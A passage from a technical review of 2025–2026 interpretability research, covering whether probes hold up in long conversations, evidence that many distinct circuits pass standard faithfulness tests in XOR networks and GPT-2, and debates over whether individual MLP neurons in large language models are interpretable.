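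The study covers only a few conversations, several of them deliberately extreme. The main probes read activations after the answer, so they cannot show that the direction causes the model's choice. The steering test used a different direction at a different position. The mechanism behind the changes is unknown. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

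*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that the directions representing persona attributes in dialogue models stayed largely stable from turn to turn. However, *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several other studies in which representations reorganised as the context grew.

### Probes trained on short sentences

None of the conversation experiments tested grammar. Grammatical number may well behave like the general facts, since no ordinary conversation gives the model a reason to treat "keys" as singular. But researchers typically train number probes on isolated sentences, and they use such sentences to find most agreement circuits and patching directions too. High accuracy on held-out sentences of the same kind doesn't show whether a direction still works in a long conversation. Even within single sentences, the LSTM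 probes of Giulianelli and colleagues transferred poorly from the subject to later words.

A direct test would place the usual minimal pairs after long texts, some of which consistently use "the keys is". Researchers could then compare the old probe with a new one trained in that context. If only the new probe succeeds, the model still encodes number, but in a different form. If both fail, the model may no longer encode it in any form a linear probe can read. Patching along the old direction would show whether it still controls the verb. The same three checks would work for a later checkpoint of the model.

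Training the probe on more varied contexts may not be enough to fix the problem. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the opposite-day exchange, and the improved probe still ranked false answers above true ones after the conversations about consciousness and chakras.

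## 2025 to 2026: whether one behaviour has one circuit

Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if a model had exactly one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which holds that each ability depends on a unique or nearly unique subnetwork. Scoring a method by how well it recovers a known circuit also assumes there is one right answer, and looking for the smallest faithful circuit assumes that small circuits share the same core.

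Redundancy was an early sign of trouble for the idea that one behaviour has one circuit. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name mover heads are ablated. As Chen and colleagues recount, McGrath and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2023, which they called the hydra effect, where another component takes over after an important head or layer is ablated. Suppose head *A* adds 3 to the score of "are" and head *B* adds 0.5, but *B* adds 3 if *A* is missing. Ablating *A* lowers the total only from 3.5 to 3, so *A* looks almost irrelevant even though it normally supplies most of the score.

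Since 2025, researchers have reported that very different subnetworks of the same model can pass the standard tests. This is a more basic problem for the idea of a single circuit than the backups, which can be treated as spare parts.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits in a tiny network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests used in circuit research single out one explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

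The team tested every subnetwork by deleting everything outside it, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. The team then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron can be read as an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations.

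The problem remained when the team started from an algorithm, as in causal abstraction. XOR can be computed as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". When both inputs are 1, the two intermediate values are both 1 in the first algorithm and both 0 in the second, so the algorithms are different accounts of what the network computes internally. The team tested two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 different ways altogether.

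As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These counts exaggerate the variety, since two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so the tests can rule out very little. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The same effect could help in language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

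### Two subnetworks of GPT-2 that share 4.1% of their edges

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask, with one number for each edge that determines whether to keep it. They call the resulting subnetworks "sheaves", meaning circuits that can still do the task when all other edges are set to zero. Many earlier tests were less strict because they filled the other edges with activations from a corrupted input.

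After finding a first subnetwork with edges *R*, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing those edges:

$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{answers}}+a\,L_{\text{size}}+b\,L_{\text{removal}}+\frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The first term rewards right answers and the second favours few edges. The third favours subnetworks whose removal ruins the full model's performance. The last term is the new penalty. In it, σ turns $l_e$ into a number between 0 and 1, and |*E*| is the number of edges in the model. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* weight the terms.

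For indirect objects, the search produced these two subnetworks:

| Subnetwork | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two subnetworks share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that belong to at least one of them. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The overlap in components is much larger, at 64.2% of the heads and MLP blocks, so the subnetworks use many of the same parts but connect them differently.

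The pattern was similar for other tasks, including two kinds of agreement from BLiMP. For determiner-noun agreement ("these eyes"), the two subnetworks scored 100% and 96.2% and shared 5.8% of their edges. For anaphor number agreement ("herself" or "themselves"), they scored 98.0% and 91.3% and shared 5.3%. Subject-verb agreement was not among the tasks.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for indirect objects 20 times. The subnetworks had about 930 edges on average, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20, which the paper takes as evidence against a common core. This does not follow, because an edge that appears in 90% of runs has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. A core of 90 such edges would therefore also leave about 11 edges shared by every run. Counting the edges that appear in most runs would be a better test.

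### Three edges and a theory

The team intersected subnetworks for indirect objects and pruned the result further, leaving three edges. These run from the token vectors to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With these edges alone, the model chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

In the full model, cutting any one of these three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduces it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing.

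When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They found good ones after splitting the task into two templates by the order of the names, and concluded that even this core is avoidable. But within each template the right answer is always in the same position. It is the first name in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". A subnetwork that always chose the first name would score 100% on this template without identifying the indirect object.

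The paper's theory explains why there should be many faithful circuits. If four edges add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer, the first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. For circuits with *s* of the model's *E* edges, this is guaranteed when

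$$\binom{E}{s}>\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\Big\rceil+1\Big)^{D}$$

Here *B* is the largest contribution of any edge, δ is the largest difference small enough to ignore, and *D* is the number of output values that must match, with at least one per prompt. A stricter condition guarantees that the two circuits also share few edges.

This makes redundancy plausible but does not prove it for GPT-2. The argument shows that two circuits match each other, but only assumes that either matches the full model. The condition is also hard to meet. Counting one edge per head and MLP block, as the proof does, gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small. If *B* equals δ, the condition holds for only about 20 output values, far fewer than a test with hundreds of prompts requires.

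### Found or built?

Training a mask sets more than 32,000 switches to get the right answers. The result may be a subnetwork that works but that the model never uses on its own, because GPT-2 never runs with most of its edges at zero. The same concern applies to powerful probes, which can learn a task themselves, and to distributed alignment search, which can change the output through a dormant pathway.

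The three-edge subnetwork may be an example. Head 7 in layer 10 is one of the two negative name mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified, so in the full model it normally lowers the score of the right name. The three-edge version cuts the head's query and key inputs, so it should attend to all tokens equally. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would then lower the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice, and "Mary" would end up with the higher score. If this explanation is right, the subnetwork gets its answers from a head that usually makes them less likely.

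Removing subnetwork A gives another reason to doubt that A and B are independent mechanisms. Chen and colleagues describe such subnetworks as active in normal operation and able to support the task independently. If so, removing A should do little harm, because B would lose only 96 of its 1,289 edges. Yet the model's accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. Either the shared edges are crucial to both subnetworks, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

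The number of alternatives also depends on how closely a circuit has to imitate the model. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask, with different random seeds. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when training rewarded only the right name, and 34.0% when it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Their own method, without the penalty, found two subnetworks for indirect objects that shared 18.5%.

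But the objection does not explain all the variation. ACDC tests edges one at a time and trains no mask. Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads within a layer, and the resulting circuits for indirect objects had about 353 edges on average but only 174 in common. Méloux and colleagues found their alternatives by listing every subnetwork. Many different circuits can therefore pass the standard tests, although nobody has shown that GPT-2 normally uses several separate mechanisms to find the indirect object.

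The controls for distributed alignment search, an untrained network and an arbitrary task, would be useful for trained masks too.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

A circuit may be necessary and sufficient for a task and still not explain how a model performs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units recur across examples, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours and two sets of science questions.

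For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's units with EAP-IG or relevance patching and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit *S* contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to *S*:

$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit reduces its accuracy no more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit.

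| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent, but they are nearly the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which was an attention sink. Removing a whole MLP block damages many abilities at once, so a drop in accuracy afterwards is weak evidence of a mechanism for one task. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

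The neuron circuits were specific, except the one for indirect objects, whose removal did not affect the task. Their low reuse is less discouraging than it looks, because many of the neurons in the top 10% may have scores too small to rank reliably. These models have 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons, so the top 10% is at least 22,000 per example, and a reuse of 3.9% is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. Yao and colleagues needed only a few dozen for agreement in Pythia-1B. Reuse also stayed low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons. A trial with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

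The two discovery methods often found different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 23% on average, and their neuron circuits by 16%. EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits were almost entirely MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%), so the kind of mechanism a researcher finds depends largely on the method.

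### A new sample, another circuit

A single method can also return different circuits for different samples of the same kind of sentence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of this instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG changes the input from corrupted to clean in *K* steps. If $a_k$ is an activation after *k* steps and $g_k$ is the gradient of the model's score with respect to it, the estimated importance is

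$$\text{EAP-IG: }\;(a_K-a_0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\qquad\qquad\text{CEAP: }\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the activation changes during only one of them. The proposed replacement, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in the activation during that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first of two steps and then stays at 3, while the gradient is 1 at the start and 0 afterwards. The activation raises the score by 3. EAP-IG estimates this effect as 3 × ½ × (1 + 0) = 1.5, and CEAP estimates it as 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3.

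Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on subject-verb agreement, indirect objects and number comparison in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they ran each method on different samples of 1,000 sentences, the CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

Faithfulness can vary widely between sentences, mostly because the score is a ratio. If changing the subject shifts the full model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21 instead of the ideal 1, even though the two shifts differ by only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad scores usually came from sentences on which the full model showed almost no preference, so such scores are a poor reason to reject a circuit.

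### When the sentence template changes

Rephrasing caused a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences that followed several templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when the researchers patched it in another.

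They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This is too pessimistic, at least for agreement. An unlimited number of templates need not require an unlimited number of circuits, and in GPT-2 small the templates formed only two groups. Templates can also require different computations. If the subject comes right before the verb, no attention head has to carry the subject's number to another position.

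Training models with most of their weights at zero, which makes circuits smaller, did not clearly yield a single circuit for each behaviour. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks.

Averaging over templates can hide such differences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition with a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the circuits' faithfulness on both tasks.

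| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 15% of the edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both, yet it looks like a successful explanation of one task. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

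Rai and colleagues then looked for similar mixtures within a task by varying the syntax, complexity or subject matter of its sentences. They tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. Some of these failures may be small, because any drop in faithfulness greater than sampling noise counted as a failure. Others were large, such as in Qwen2.5-7B, where a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

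Their remedy is to cluster the examples by which edges have high attribution scores, then extract one circuit per cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters separated the variants almost perfectly for indirect objects and fairly well for boxes. But the new circuits had clearly different roles in only four of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. Any errors in the attribution scores also affect the clusters and circuits.

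### Many circuits, one mechanism

Defenders of circuit research can reply that different circuits may be partial copies of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then unrelated words, then "A B C", and must predict "D". The task had five conditions, four with words from different frequency ranges in the training data and one mixed control. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each model in each condition.

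In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same frequency range shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and two circuits for different ranges shared 36.6%. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that rare and common words have partly separate machinery. However, three further tests found no reliable evidence of this:

- Circuits from different samples of the same frequency range were almost equally accurate on each other's sentences.
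- Edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much.
- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

The team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the text, to check whether its tests could detect a real difference. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

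A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The subjects were rare, moderately common or common nouns, each followed by an attractor. The circuits had different edges but transferred broadly, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy in all five models. Since every sentence had the same basic structure, this result is compatible with the two groups of templates in GPT-2 small.

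Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times, keeping the edges that appear in most runs and testing the result under other conditions. They also warn against keeping every outgoing connection from a selected component, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of only 12%, but restoring all the other outgoing connections of the same components raised it by 85 points.

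### Which claims survive

A more pragmatic reply is that explanations do not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, a circuit is good enough if it lets researchers predict and control the model. Chen and colleagues likewise consider circuits meaningful, as long as nobody mistakes one for the only mechanism. Li and Subramani suggest that components shared by many tasks may help models generalise, which would make the components themselves worth studying.

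The pragmatic reply still requires a circuit to be useful, and a circuit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs in the next gives little control. Researchers have to test usefulness, like uniqueness, on sentences they did not use to find the circuit.

Claims about interventions in the full model are the safest. If patching a head changes "is" to "are" in a certain kind of sentence, the head affects agreement there, even if other parts of the model do too. A claim that a subnetwork is sufficient can also be valid if it specifies the ablation, the sentences and the measure of success.

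Comparisons based on overlap alone are much weaker evidence. Circuits with little overlap may still use the same mechanism, since the copying circuits differed but worked on each other's inputs. Two tasks can also overlap heavily without sharing an algorithm. For example, addition and science questions can share MLP blocks that almost every task needs.

The claim that one circuit produces a behaviour without any contribution from the rest of the model has the least support. Even the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B is one route to agreement, and the model may have others.

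## 2026: the return to single neurons in large models

The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. By 2023, many researchers had abandoned neurons for the features that sparse autoencoders learn. But those features require training a separate dictionary for each model and each checkpoint of interest, and the dictionary's reconstructions are imperfect. Neurons need no dictionary and introduce no reconstruction error, so several groups re-examined whether they were as hard to interpret, and their circuits as large, as researchers had thought.

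### Two meanings of "neuron"

Marks and colleagues had found that agreement circuits needed far more neurons than features, but their "neurons" were coordinates of a block's output or of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison with the hidden units inside the MLP blocks. If $a_i$ is the activation of hidden neuron *i* and $w_i$ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, then

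$$\text{MLP output}=\sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied, each $w_i$ has 4,096 coordinates. When a plural subject changes the activation of one neuron, nearly all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output change too. Someone counting coordinates will therefore find thousands of units, even though only one neuron's activation changed.

The team used the same four sentence structures as Marks and colleagues. For each structure, they ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs, kept the top ones, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at different positions in the sentence as separate neurons. When they ranked with integrated gradients, as the earlier study had, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits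 of autoencoder features.

Relevance patching closed the remaining gap. Llama's neurons, like Gemma's, multiply two readings of the residual stream, so multiplying each reading by its gradient counts the activation twice. If the readings are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but the first reading gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6 and the second gets 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12. The "half rule" corrects this by halving both credits. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Hidden neurons kept their advantage over output coordinates when the team ranked them using only the first sentence of each pair.

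Two hundred is a tiny share of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons, but the circuit covers only the part of the mechanism that differs between singular and plural subjects. The other neurons keep their average activations, which still support whatever all the test sentences have in common, and the attention heads keep running. A person can read a list of 200 neurons, but the connections are far less sparse. The top 1,000 neurons have up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and Arora and colleagues kept about 100,000 to get a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram.

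### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also used neurons to repeat one of Anthropic's transcoder experiments. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large enough attribution score. The team picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups. One group responded to places in Texas, and another promoted the names of capitals. The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's first choice of answer for every group except "state", in ways that fitted the groups' labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

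One neuron in layer 23 had an effect across the whole set of questions. The team could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

This is good evidence that some neurons carry a recognisable step of the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because Arora and colleagues chose 23 of 257 neurons for their clear descriptions and chose a separate factor for each group. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for people to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

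### One main job per pole

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much stronger claim that researchers had misdiagnosed polysemantic neurons from the start. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

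Part of the argument comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier on which researchers built much of the early case for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, a change that added no neurons should not have helped so much. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had several neurons for particular kinds of car.

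For language models, the essay counts "poles" instead of neurons. In models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. For example, the agreement neuron that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B has a plural pole and a singular pole.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, OpenAI counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as well explained, even by its most generous measure. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and tools have changed. Counting poles also makes a high score easier to reach, since a neuron with two opposite meanings becomes two units with one meaning each.

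The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new triggers from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see two triggers that seem unrelated. The neuron's history explains how they came together, and if this pattern holds generally, it is a better explanation than arbitrary packing. But a person who sees the neuron active still needs to know which trigger caused it. Relatedness is also a loose standard, because a determined reader can find some link between most pairs of phrases after the fact.

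Cammarata notes that the share changes with the layer, the treatment of weak activations and the definition of "one thing", and warns against relying on a single score. In small samples restricted to strong activations, the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%.

### Modes and descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's more technical evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

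The first test measured how many neurons matter at once. At each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this increase would cut the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. A different set of neurons is weak at each token, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

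For the second test, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output in different texts. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode whose causal effect far outweighed the others. This test defines a neuron's function more strictly than a comparison of the texts that activate it, because it depends on how the rest of the model uses the neuron.

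AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team checked the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range of strong activations. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
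- A model wrote new text from the description, and the text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first check is fairly easy to pass. Few random passages mention Colorado, so the label "Colorado" could score well even for a neuron that responds to every western state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% is more informative because, unlike the 2023 scores, it measures an effect on the model's predictions. It applies only to strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, since neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

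All three results depend on the texts that the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to anticipate surprising behaviour, so its methods should work on unusual inputs. The post calls for tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It adds that a description should tell a researcher more than the prompt already does. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

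### How many neurons one token needs

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep at each token to stay within it. In the four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

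| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons is a better guide than the percentage to how much work an explanation would take, because a researcher has to account for each neuron. The 200 neurons for agreement explain one contrast between two verb forms, while the figures in the table cover everything that goes into predicting a token.

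Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, the share of neurons it kept as the strongest, also excludes the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token and that the team left unchanged. inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

A further experiment tested selectivity, the tendency of a neuron's strongest activations to fall on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens without the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens into groups. The experiment did not include Goodfire's model, in which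 the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

None of this refutes the estimate that 90% of poles have one main function, because a model could use 286,000 neurons at a token and each could still be easy to describe. A direct test would have people or models label a random sample of poles under rules fixed in advance. inneratom-ai has announced a study of this kind.

### What a neuron writes

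*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most neuron descriptions state what activates it. Whatever the text is about, a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of a fixed vector, $w_i$. Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in late November.

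Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes the name "John" after a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output both times, although the prompts are about unrelated subjects. The automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

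Layer 28 is close to the output, but the vectors from neurons in earlier layers are harder to translate into words. To translate them, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each later value changes when each earlier value changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix per layer, which converts a vector in that layer into the words it tends to promote.

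The study took up three objections to neurons:

1. *Neurons mix unrelated concepts.* The researchers read what neurons added in a sample of cases. In about 1% of them or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
2. *The code changes from layer to layer.* They moved neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons at different depths.
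3. *Facts are spread over many neurons.* They changed neurons until the model got a fact wrong. This usually took many neurons, but most of those involved represented concepts related to the fact.

The third result supports the objection but gives reason to doubt its importance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 neurons each add 0.2 to the right answer's score, which is 3 higher than the next answer's. Switching off 15 of them would only produce a tie. No single neuron stores the fact, but a researcher could still read what each of the 30 contributes. Editing or removing a fact remains difficult in practice because it is spread across many neurons.

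The first result concerns only two concepts in the same case, and a neuron could still serve different purposes in different texts. The result also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy slopes to the lens and corrupt the average, so they built an improved version. Grammar may pose a further difficulty, because a neuron that marks the end of a relative clause may not correspond to any word, whereas one that promotes "are", "were" and "have" would be easy to recognise from a list of words.

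In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did, which is an advantage because neurons need no labels or training. The detection result agrees with Google DeepMind's earlier finding that probes work better than autoencoder features when labelled examples exist.

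### Readable parts and unexplained behaviour

Researchers elsewhere at Anthropic still treat neurons as polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. They also describe a problem that would remain even if every unit were perfectly readable. Units are connected through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are units, so two units can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together. These "interference weights" are useless or harmful to the model, but someone trying to read the mechanism from the weights would mistake them for part of it. Goodfire's method partly avoids this problem because it traces connections on actual texts.

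An older image classifier, AlexNet, also provides evidence against using neurons as the unit of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares its neurons with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and finds that the components explain the network more completely and are easier to interpret. This is weaker evidence against Cammarata's claim about modern networks, since AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits.

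The more serious objection is that describing every part of a model does not explain what the model does. In the Dallas example, the diagram omits 234 of the 257 neurons. Li and Subramani found that the highest-scoring neurons hardly recur from one example of a task to the next, so an explanation of one sentence may not apply to another. Descriptions of neurons, like attribution graphs, cannot show why the attention heads select "keys" over "cabinet".

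Yao and colleagues came closer to a full explanation by describing how the parts of their circuit interact, but this took a lot of work for one contrast in a small model.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

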